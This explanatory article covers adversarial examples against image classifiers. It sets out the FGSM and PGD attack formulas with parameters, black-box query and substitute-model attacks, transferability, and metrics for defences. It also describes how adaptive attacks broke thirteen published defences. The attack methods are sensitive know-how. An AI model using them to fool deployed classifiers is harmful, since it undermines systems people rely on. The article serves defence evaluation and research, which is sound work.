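# Recovering the accuracy of image classifiers under adversarial attack: adversarial training and other defence algorithms

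## How small changes to an image destroy a classifier's accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "frog", "truck" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that engineers fit to labelled pictures. On new pictures of the same kind, a good network returns the right label almost every time. Since 2013 researchers have known that the same network can fail on almost every picture once somebody changes the pixels by amounts that a person would hardly notice. A picture that someone has deliberately altered in this way to make a classifier mislabel it is called an adversarial example. The defences that researchers have proposed since then try to recover the lost accuracy, and understanding them requires a fairly precise description of what the attacker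 does.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in total, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. From the resulting list, x, the network computes a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as the network's confidence in each class.

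Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(x, y), where y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. To train the network, an engineer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes that measure how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. The engineer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

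The attacker also uses gradients, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one slope for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

Nearly all results in this field come from four image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and airplanes, with 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet is larger. Its standard version has a thousand classes, and researchers commonly shrink its photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which still leaves 150,528 values per image. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images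 it labels correctly.

### What counts as a small change

Most papers measure the change from an image x to an altered image x′ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The experimenter picks a norm, and the attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is called the perturbation budget. If a classifier f gives x its correct label y, then x′ is an adversarial example when it is within the budget and f(x′) ≠ y.

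*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of that last condition: the label changes, the new label is wrong for the altered image, or the new label is wrong for the original image. These are nearly equivalent when the classifier labelled the original correctly and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. The budget is there to keep the change that small. If an attacker redraws a 3 as an 8, the classifier is right to label it an 8.

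The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker can move each pixel value up or down by as many as eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3.1% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may change by the full amount at once, which gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ℓ2 budget limits only this overall length, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

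The appropriate budget depends on the test set. MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, so a person can still read them after quite large changes, and experimenters often allow 0.25 or 0.3, roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, disputing an earlier paper's claim of 70% accuracy at 0.7.

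### Why direction matters more than size

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), but the idea is older. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1, more than fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

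The size of the change doesn't explain much of the loss of accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, and others blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is instead enough to cause them when an input has many dimensions.

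Take the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If the attacker adds a change δ, the score moves by w·δ, which is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all the pixel values. No δᵢ may exceed ε in size. The attacker therefore pushes every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, and every term in the sum then has the same sign. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-sized image with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, that comes to

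3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

although no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. If the score is the log-odds of "frog" against "truck", a shift of 0.96 takes a 70% confidence in "frog" down to 47%, and the label flips.

If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, the terms mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than with deliberately chosen signs. The shift from random changes grows in proportion to the square root of n rather than to n itself, which is why the classifier still recognised the noisy digits.

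The formula also suggests that bigger images should be easier to attack, provided the weights do not shrink to compensate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by scaling the same photographs down to several resolutions and attacking classifiers at each one. As resolution rose, attacks needed steadily smaller changes per pixel to reach a given success rate. The researchers do not settle whether this is due to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the way people build neural networks, partly because real image classes turned out to be far more tightly concentrated than the geometric theories assume.

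### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image its loss is roughly so:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(x, y).

The first term on the right is fixed. The attacker wants the second to be as large as possible with no δᵢ above ε, and that is the problem of the linear classifier again, with the gradient in the place of the weights. The solution is the same too: move every value by ε in the direction of its slope's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

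x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient computation. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient, without the sign.) For a two-class linear classifier, no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging change, but at the same ε it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

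### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The linear approximation gets worse with distance from x. The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε.
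2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the *original* image to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything within the valid range of pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

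On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. Seven steps of 2 could move a value by 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. For example, if a value is originally 120 and the attack starts it at 125, one upward step takes it to 127. The next would take it to 129, but the projection limits it to 128.

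The random start lets the attacker try again from somewhere else, which helps because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart, but at very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Even if PGD fails to fool the classifier on an image, there may be an adversarial example that it missed, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

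The difference between one step and many is large. An undefended network in their experiments labelled 95.2% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under FGSM it kept 32.7%, and under 20-step PGD 3.5%. (AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that testers run without tuning, takes a widely used undefended CIFAR-10 model from 94.78% to 0%.)

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

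FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so the attacker must have the network itself. This is a white-box attack, which NIST defines as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit images and read the answers. NIST calls anything in between, such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the weights, a "gray-box" attack.

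If the system returns its scores, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the system already misclassifies and move along the boundary between two labels towards the original image. Recent methods of these two kinds typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, according to NIST. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with FGSM or PGD, and try the resulting images on the target, which may misclassify them too.

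White-box access assumes a lot about the attacker, and real attackers often use much cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing gradients. Researchers still test defences in the white-box setting because it shows how a system performs in the worst case, and because a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how it works fails once they find out.

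All these attacks change the input to a model after it has been trained. NIST calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, labels or weights before the model is deployed. Norms, budgets and robust accuracy, as defined for adversarial examples, describe evasion attacks.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

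Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on that adversarial images made for one network can also fool another. They trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. With changes of 0.06 per pixel, adversarial images made for a network trained on the first half raised the error of a network trained on the second half to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they increased the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43% with adversarial images and 2.7% with random noise.

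How well an attack transfers to another model depends heavily on how similar the two models are. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet-type images and a budget of 16/255. Ten steps of iterated FGSM (PGD without the random start) fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which uses the quite different transformer design, only 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it transferred better, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and ViT 11.9%. The extra steps seem to fit the changes to features specific to the attacked network.

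Mądry and colleagues used two undefended CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Images made by running PGD on one network reduced the other's accuracy to 0.0%. A direct PGD attack with the same number of steps left such a network with 4.1% accuracy, which is further evidence that PGD on a model's own gradients does not always find the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If the direction of a change matters most, any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work, so adversarial examples fill wide regions instead of tiny pockets. Networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar effective weights, so they are vulnerable to changes in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing the mistakes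 of a deep network and a simple linear classifier on the same adversarial images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

This account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measures exactly where a network is linear and finds more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the premise that an image and its adversarial version share one linear region. Similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer either. Similarity is symmetric, but *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that examples may transfer well from model A to model B and poorly from B to A. It suggests that fine roughness in the source model's loss hinders transfer, and that an attacker should average the gradient over nearby points. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues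 later raised one iterative attack's success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9% by adding information from neighbouring points.

Another proposal is that networks rely on patterns in the pixels that predict the label but mean nothing to people. NIST mentions this as a possible reason for adversarial examples in general. If different networks learn the same patterns, an attack that disturbs those patterns will disrupt all of the networks. An experiment in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) is consistent with this. Attacks on the raw pixels transferred well between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, while attacks on the networks' internal layers mostly did not, so the networks seem to be similar in how they connect pixels to labels rather than in their internal workings.

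Defences change which networks an attack transfers to. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that networks trained on attacked images share weak spots even across architectures, and that plain PGD transfers better among them than among ordinary networks of different architectures. PGD hardly transfers between the two groups. Mądry and colleagues made PGD images on an undefended network and tested them on a network of the same architecture that they had trained on attacked images. The second network labelled 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% of the unaltered images.

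## How recovered accuracy is calculated

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and it classified 86.0% of the transferred PGD images correctly. That is 98.5% of the network's own accuracy on clean images, but only about 90% of an undefended network's clean accuracy. A paper could report either percentage as the accuracy that the defence recovered. Researchers have also used at least two other measures with similar names.

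### Four measures from one set of counts

In an invented test of 1,000 images, an undefended classifier labels 960 correctly. Under attack, it labels 160 of those 960 correctly, so the attack succeeds on 800 images. A defended classifier correctly labels 860 of the unaltered images and 600 of the attacked ones. Those 600 consist of 496 of the 800 images on which the attack succeeded, 100 of the 160 on which it failed, and 4 of the 40 that the undefended classifier got wrong before the attack.

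| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | (600 − 160) / 1,000 | 44 points |
| Recovered share | (600 − 160) / (960 − 160) | 55% |
| Share of successful attacks put right | 496 / 800 | 62% |
| Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 600 / 860 | 70% |

The gain is the defended model's accuracy under attack (the robust accuracy, here 60%) minus the undefended model's accuracy under the same attack (the attacked accuracy, here 16%). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this the "defense accuracy improvement" and judges it relative to the attacked accuracy. If the undefended model is still 85% accurate under attack, a gain of 10 points may count as good. If it is 40% accurate, a defence should add at least 25 points. At 99%, a defence can add almost nothing and only needs to avoid making the model worse.

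The recovered share takes account of that starting point. With C for the clean accuracy of the undefended model, A for the attacked accuracy and R for the robust accuracy, it is

recovered share = (R − A) / (C − A).

The denominator is the accuracy that the attack destroyed, and the numerator is the part of it that the defence brought back.

The third measure follows individual images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the "destruction rate", to find out how many adversarial images stop working after being printed and photographed. They count the images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered, wrongly after the attack, and correctly again after the transformation, then divide by the number that meet the first two conditions. Researchers later applied the same idea to defences. *ODDR* (2023) uses a "recovery rate"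 for object detectors, which is the number of outputs that the defence restores divided by the number of successful attacks.

In the invented test, the destruction rate is 62% and the recovered share is 55%, because the recovered share also includes the defence's effect on the other images. The defence corrected 496 images that the attack had caused the classifier to get wrong, lost 60 that the undefended classifier had got right despite the attack, and gained 4 that it had got wrong even without the attack, for a net gain of 440. The destruction rate also requires a fixed attack set, which is a set of adversarial images that the tester makes once and reuses. An attacker who targets the defended model would make different images.

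Dividing robust accuracy by the defended model's clean accuracy gives the highest figure of the four. *BUZz* (2019) defines "defense accuracy" as one minus the attacker's success rate, measured only on images that the defended model classifies correctly when not under attack. Multiplying this figure by the defended model's clean accuracy converts it to a share of all test images (0.70 × 0.86 = 0.60). *BUZz* also lets a defence answer "adversarial" instead of naming a class, and counts that answer as a failed attack.

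### What 0, 1 and negative values mean

The recovered share isn't specific to images or labels. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, use the same formula for agents that control simulated robots from camera images with the help of a learned model of how their surroundings will change. Instead of accuracy they measure the agent's return, which is its score on the task, or its success rate:

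Rec = (return with attack and defence − return with attack) / (clean return − return with attack).

A score of 0 means that the defence recovered none of the performance lost to the attack, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. A negative score means that the agent would have done better under attack without the defence. Suppose an agent earns 900 points without an attack and 300 under attack. If a defence raises the score under attack to 450 points, it recovers 150 of the 600 lost points, which gives a score of 0.25. If the defence instead lowers the agent's points to 240, the score is −0.10.

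Scores can be negative. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, median filtering (which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and added Gaussian noise. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the first two recovered the most, while noise recovered little and reduced performance further on some tasks. Of the eight tasks, recovery was highest on average for sliding a plate, where the table, plate and goal remain recognisable in a smoothed image. It was lowest for balancing a pole on a cart, probably because smoothing blurs the thin pole that the agent has to watch.

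Zhang and colleagues also compute the score against an attacker who takes the defence into account, and report the drop as an "adaptive gap". A small gap does not by itself mean that a defence works well. Gaussian noise had a smaller gap than the other two, but it had recovered little accuracy to begin with.

The clean return in the denominator is the undefended agent's, and the formula doesn't include the defended agent's performance when it isn't under attack. The same is true of the recovered share for image classifiers, so a defence could have a respectable recovered share and still mislabel many unattacked images.

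### A worked comparison from RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. As of April 2026, the bottom entry in its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is an undefended model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under attack. Since A is zero, the recovered share is R/C.

In the table, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Dividing 44.04 by 94.78 gives a recovered share of 46.5%. The top model, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy, 73.71% robust accuracy and a recovered share of 77.8%. A third entry is a small five-layer network from 2020, trained so that its makers could prove some of its answers safe from attack.

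| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ own clean accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| Five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 73.0% | 34.4% |

The five-layer network is less accurate than the model of Mądry and colleagues both with and without an attack. It looks far better when each model's robust accuracy is divided by its own clean accuracy (73.0% against 50.5%), because a model that classifies few images correctly without an attack has few correct classifications to lose. This is a good reason to prefer the recovered share, which measures every defence against the same undefended model.

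The 31-point gap between 46.5% and 77.8% reflects bigger networks and more data as well as better training methods. All the large models are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks named by depth and width. The undefended model is a WideResNet-28-10, Mądry and colleagues' is a 34-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues' is a much larger 94-16, which was also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

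The numerator can also change, because a stronger attack may lower the accuracy under attack. Both that accuracy and the recovered share are therefore only upper limits. RobustBench lists, beside the AutoAttack result, the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported. One defence, which replaces a standard component of the network with one that passes on only the largest signals, scores 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a more persistent attack. This lowers its recovered share from 19.5% to 7.8%.

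### When only some of the images are attacked

Robust accuracy describes a world in which somebody attacks every image, and clean accuracy one in which nobody does. If an attacker alters a fraction p of the inputs, the accuracy to expect is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) use this formula for photographs of road signs that they had put black and white stickers on, and call the result "post-defense accuracy".

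A defence usually costs some clean accuracy and gains some accuracy under attack. It pays off once p exceeds

p* = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + accuracy gained under attack).

The model of Mądry and colleagues loses 94.78 − 87.14 = 7.64 points on clean images and gains 44.04 on adversarial ones, so p* = 7.64/51.68, or about 14.8%. If fewer than about one image in seven is adversarial, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues loses only 1.10 points and gains 73.71, so it is more accurate than the undefended model once p exceeds about 1.5%. If one image in twenty is adversarial, the expected accuracies are 90.0% for the undefended model, 85.0% for that of Mądry and colleagues and 92.7% for that of Bartoldson and colleagues. The five-layer network breaks even only when about 61% of its inputs are adversarial.

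These thresholds depend heavily on the choice of undefended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects clean accuracies for undefended CIFAR-10 models, and the table uses three of them as alternatives. The first is a WideResNet-28-10 with 96.00% accuracy, which has the same architecture as RobustBench's undefended model but scores higher. The second is a WideResNet-40-8, which Bunzel uses as a stand-in for some larger networks that have no exact published figure. The third is the best model of any kind. The table assumes that each of them would also fall to 0% under attack.

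| Undefended model | Clean accuracy | Mądry: recovered share | Mądry: p* | Bartoldson: recovered share | Bartoldson: p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's own | 94.78% | 46.5% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 1.5% |
| WideResNet-40-8 | 95.34% | 46.2% | 15.7% | 77.3% | 2.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.00% | 45.9% | 16.7% | 76.8% | 3.1% |
| Best of any kind | 99.50% | 44.3% | 21.9% | 74.1% | 7.3% |

Using the best undefended model for comparison hardly changes the recovered share, because a few points make little difference to a denominator of about 95. The break-even rate for the model of Bartoldson and colleagues rises almost fivefold, because it depends on the lost accuracy, a small difference between two large numbers, which increases from 1.10 to 5.82 points.

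The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. Mistakes provoked by an attacker may well do more damage than accidental ones, in which case the defence is worth using at a lower rate of attack. The rate of attack, p, is also usually unknown in advance. Zhao and Stamm assumed that half of all signs carry stickers. Their undefended classifier was right every time without stickers and wrong every time with them, so it scores 50% on their measure. A median filter corrected 37.8% of the attacked signs but caused errors on a third of the others, scoring 52.2%. One of their own defences, which uses no information about the attack, corrected 41.0% and caused errors on 0.2%, scoring 70.4%. The two defences corrected similar shares of the attacked signs, but the filter breaks even only when 47% of signs carry stickers, compared with 0.4% for the other defence.

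### Weak attacks and small denominators

If the attack is weak, C − A is small, and a few images can change the recovered share a lot. Suppose an undefended model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, a weak attack reduces that number to 900, and a defence raises it to 930. The recovered share is 30/50, or 60%, although the defence has changed the outcome for only 3% of the images. Ten more correct images would raise the share to 80%. If the attack had reduced the number of correct images to zero, the same ten images would have raised the share by about one percentage point.

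Averaging the ratios makes this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues compute their score separately for each budget, task and attack, then take the mean. At the smallest budgets the attack may barely lower the return, and those unstable ratios count as much as the others. Averaging the returns first and dividing once would avoid the problem. A recovered share is hard to interpret without C, A and R. If a paper reports these and the defended model's clean accuracy, readers can calculate all the other measures except the destruction rate.

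### Counting only the images that the model first got right

Many papers leave out test images that the undefended model already mislabels. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) tested a defence that replaces some pixels at random with their neighbours and then smooths the image. They drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures and used only the 76% that the undefended ResNet-50 labelled correctly. An attacker who didn't know about the defence used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack to reduce accuracy on these pictures from 100% to 4.8%. The defence, using a majority vote over ten runs, raised accuracy to 98.0%, which the paper reported as "98% recovery".

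They left out images that the classifier already mislabelled because an attacker can return such an image unchanged and claim a success, so it can't be used to measure the attack or the defence. Whether the unchanged image counts as a success depends on the definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three definitions. One requires a label that is wrong for the original image and would count the unchanged image, while another requires the label to change and would not.

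The 98.0% isn't comparable with a robust accuracy over a whole test set, because leaving out 24% of the pictures inflates it. If the defence corrects none of those pictures, the attack lowers accuracy over all 1,000 from 76% to 3.6%, and the defence raises it to 74.5%. The recovered share is 97.9% with or without them, because leaving them out multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

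A stricter selection also leaves out the images on which the attack failed. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) uses test images on which the undefended model scores 100% before the attack and 0% after it. On such a set, the robust accuracy, the recovered share and the destruction rate are equal, but the set excludes images that the undefended model gets right under attack and the defence may get wrong. The paper reports results on excluded images separately, for a defence that transforms each image at random several times and takes a majority vote. The vote got only 65.7% of the images on which the attack had failed right, compared with 100% for the undefended model. It also corrected 12.3% of the unaltered images that the undefended model had mislabelled. Replacing the vote with a second classifier raised the two figures to 79.5% and 18.1%.

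### Small samples

In Zhao and Stamm's best result, a defence corrected the classification of 83 of 90 photographs of attacked signs (92.2%), in a test where the defender knew where the stickers were. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, is about 85% to 96%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the photographs show the same six signs with fifteen sticker patterns each, and photographs of the same sign are not independent.

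When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 points with 102 images, the number Kurakin and colleagues used in one experiment, and about ±3 points with 1,000, the number *ODDR* uses to measure classification. The 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a margin of about ±0.9 points. The top three models on the leaderboard have robust accuracies of 73.71%, 73.10% and 71.59%, so sampling error alone could explain the order of the first two.

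### Easy test images

A large sample doesn't help if the images are unusually easy to defend. To show how much this matters, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020, *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*) downloaded about a million pictures from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that three different networks all labelled correctly. They then attacked these with PGD at a budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5/255. Only 15,554 kept the right label on all three networks, and these became the "robust" set.

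Pestana and colleagues next compared robust and non-robust pictures at a budget of 0.04, four times as large. They used two defences of the time that process the image before it is classified. For a ResNet with the better of the two, ResUpNet, the results were:

| Test images | Clean accuracy, undefended | Attacked accuracy | Robust accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 81.2% | 0% | 6% | 7.4% |
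| Robust | 98.0% | 17.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

Both rows use the same network, attack and defence. The contrast is partly built in, because Pestana and colleagues chose the robust pictures for having survived a weaker version of the same attack. The 6% may also be too low. In a second comparison, on sets of 5,000 pictures, the same defence restored the ResNet's original answer for 14% to 27% of the non-robust pictures and 77% to 79% of the robust ones. The choice of pictures still makes a large difference, yet a paper may mention it only in passing.

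Both defences are now old, but the warning about test sets still applies. Pestana and colleagues say that some defence papers reported scores close to 100% by using hand-picked clean images, and that images which several networks label correctly are easier to recover than others. The robust set also has no images for 396 of the 1,000 classes. Texture seems to be part of what makes an image easy to recover, since a simple classifier using only texture statistics could tell robust images from non-robust ones 75% of the time.

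Pestana and colleagues propose reporting the share of test images that withstand the attack with no defence, to show when a test set is easy. This share is nearly the same as the attacked accuracy, which the recovered share already subtracts. In their own results, the subtraction isn't enough to correct for an easy test set, because the robust images that the attack did fool were also much easier for a defence to correct.

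## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Prakash and colleagues' 98% is limited by the choice of pictures and also by the attacker, who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew that the system would swap and smooth pixels would have looked for changes that survive this treatment. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) lists their method, pixel deflection, among the defences that such attackers have since broken. To interpret a recovered share, a reader therefore also needs to know whether the attacker recomputed the images for the defended system.

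### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

To test a defence on a fixed attack set, the tester attacks the undefended model, for instance with PGD, and saves the altered images. The tester then runs the defended system on these images and counts how many it labels correctly. Because the images don't depend on the defence, the tester can reuse them for any number of defences, so comparisons are quick and take little compute.

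An adaptive test begins with the finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that somebody constructs after the defender has settled every detail, using all of those details and respecting only the agreed limits, such as the budget. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The attacker receives the whole system: the weights, any processing of the image, any detector, and the way the system makes random choices.
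2. The attacker works out why standard attacks might fail on this system, and picks a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
3. The attacker computes new images against the whole system, from several starting points, until extra steps bring no extra successes.
4. The tester counts an image as correctly labelled only if every attempt on it failed.

If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may attack the new version. In the formula for the recovered share, A and R now come from different images, because the attacker makes one set for the undefended model and another for the defended one. Each figure therefore reflects a serious attack on the model concerned.

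Mixup Inference, a defence from 2020, appeared far more effective when the attacker ignored it than when the attack took it into account. It blends the input with other images several times and averages the network's scores for the blends. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding it to a network that already had 42.5% accuracy under attack. When the attacker ignored the blending, accuracy was 63.4%, a gain of 20.9 points. An adaptive attack in the original paper had reduced accuracy to about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their own attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, a gain of 1.4 points over the undefended network.

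A defence that does badly on a fixed set of attack images has failed, since an attacker could use those same images. Doing well shows only that those images no longer work. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that withstanding an attacker who doesn't know the defence is a bare minimum. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence may still hold a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image meet these conditions, but a single random vector that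 the system always adds to its output doesn't, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing the output with the expected one and then subtract it.

Even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that calculating the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

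### Thirteen defences re-tested

Adaptive tests were rare in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences were now robust. They picked thirteen that had passed peer review at three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. They bypassed all thirteen by reading each paper and its code, writing down why the original test might have fallen short, and building an attack to check.

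These are the results for six of the defences, all on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets:

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy in re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Passes on only the largest signals in each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
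| Error-correcting codes | Combines yes-or-no answers from several networks | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | Averages scores over blended images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

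Some of the other defences need different measures. One detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but in the re-test it caught none of the adversarial images, all of which still fooled the classifier. Another defence was meant to stop attacks that alter only a few pixels. The attacker had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a model with no defence.

Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks that their designers called adaptive. Often the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or had stopped too soon. The designers of the ensemble in the table had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Larger steps cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 of them cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack then reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few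 times reduced it to zero. A tester who had stopped at any of these points could have published that figure as the ensemble's robust accuracy.

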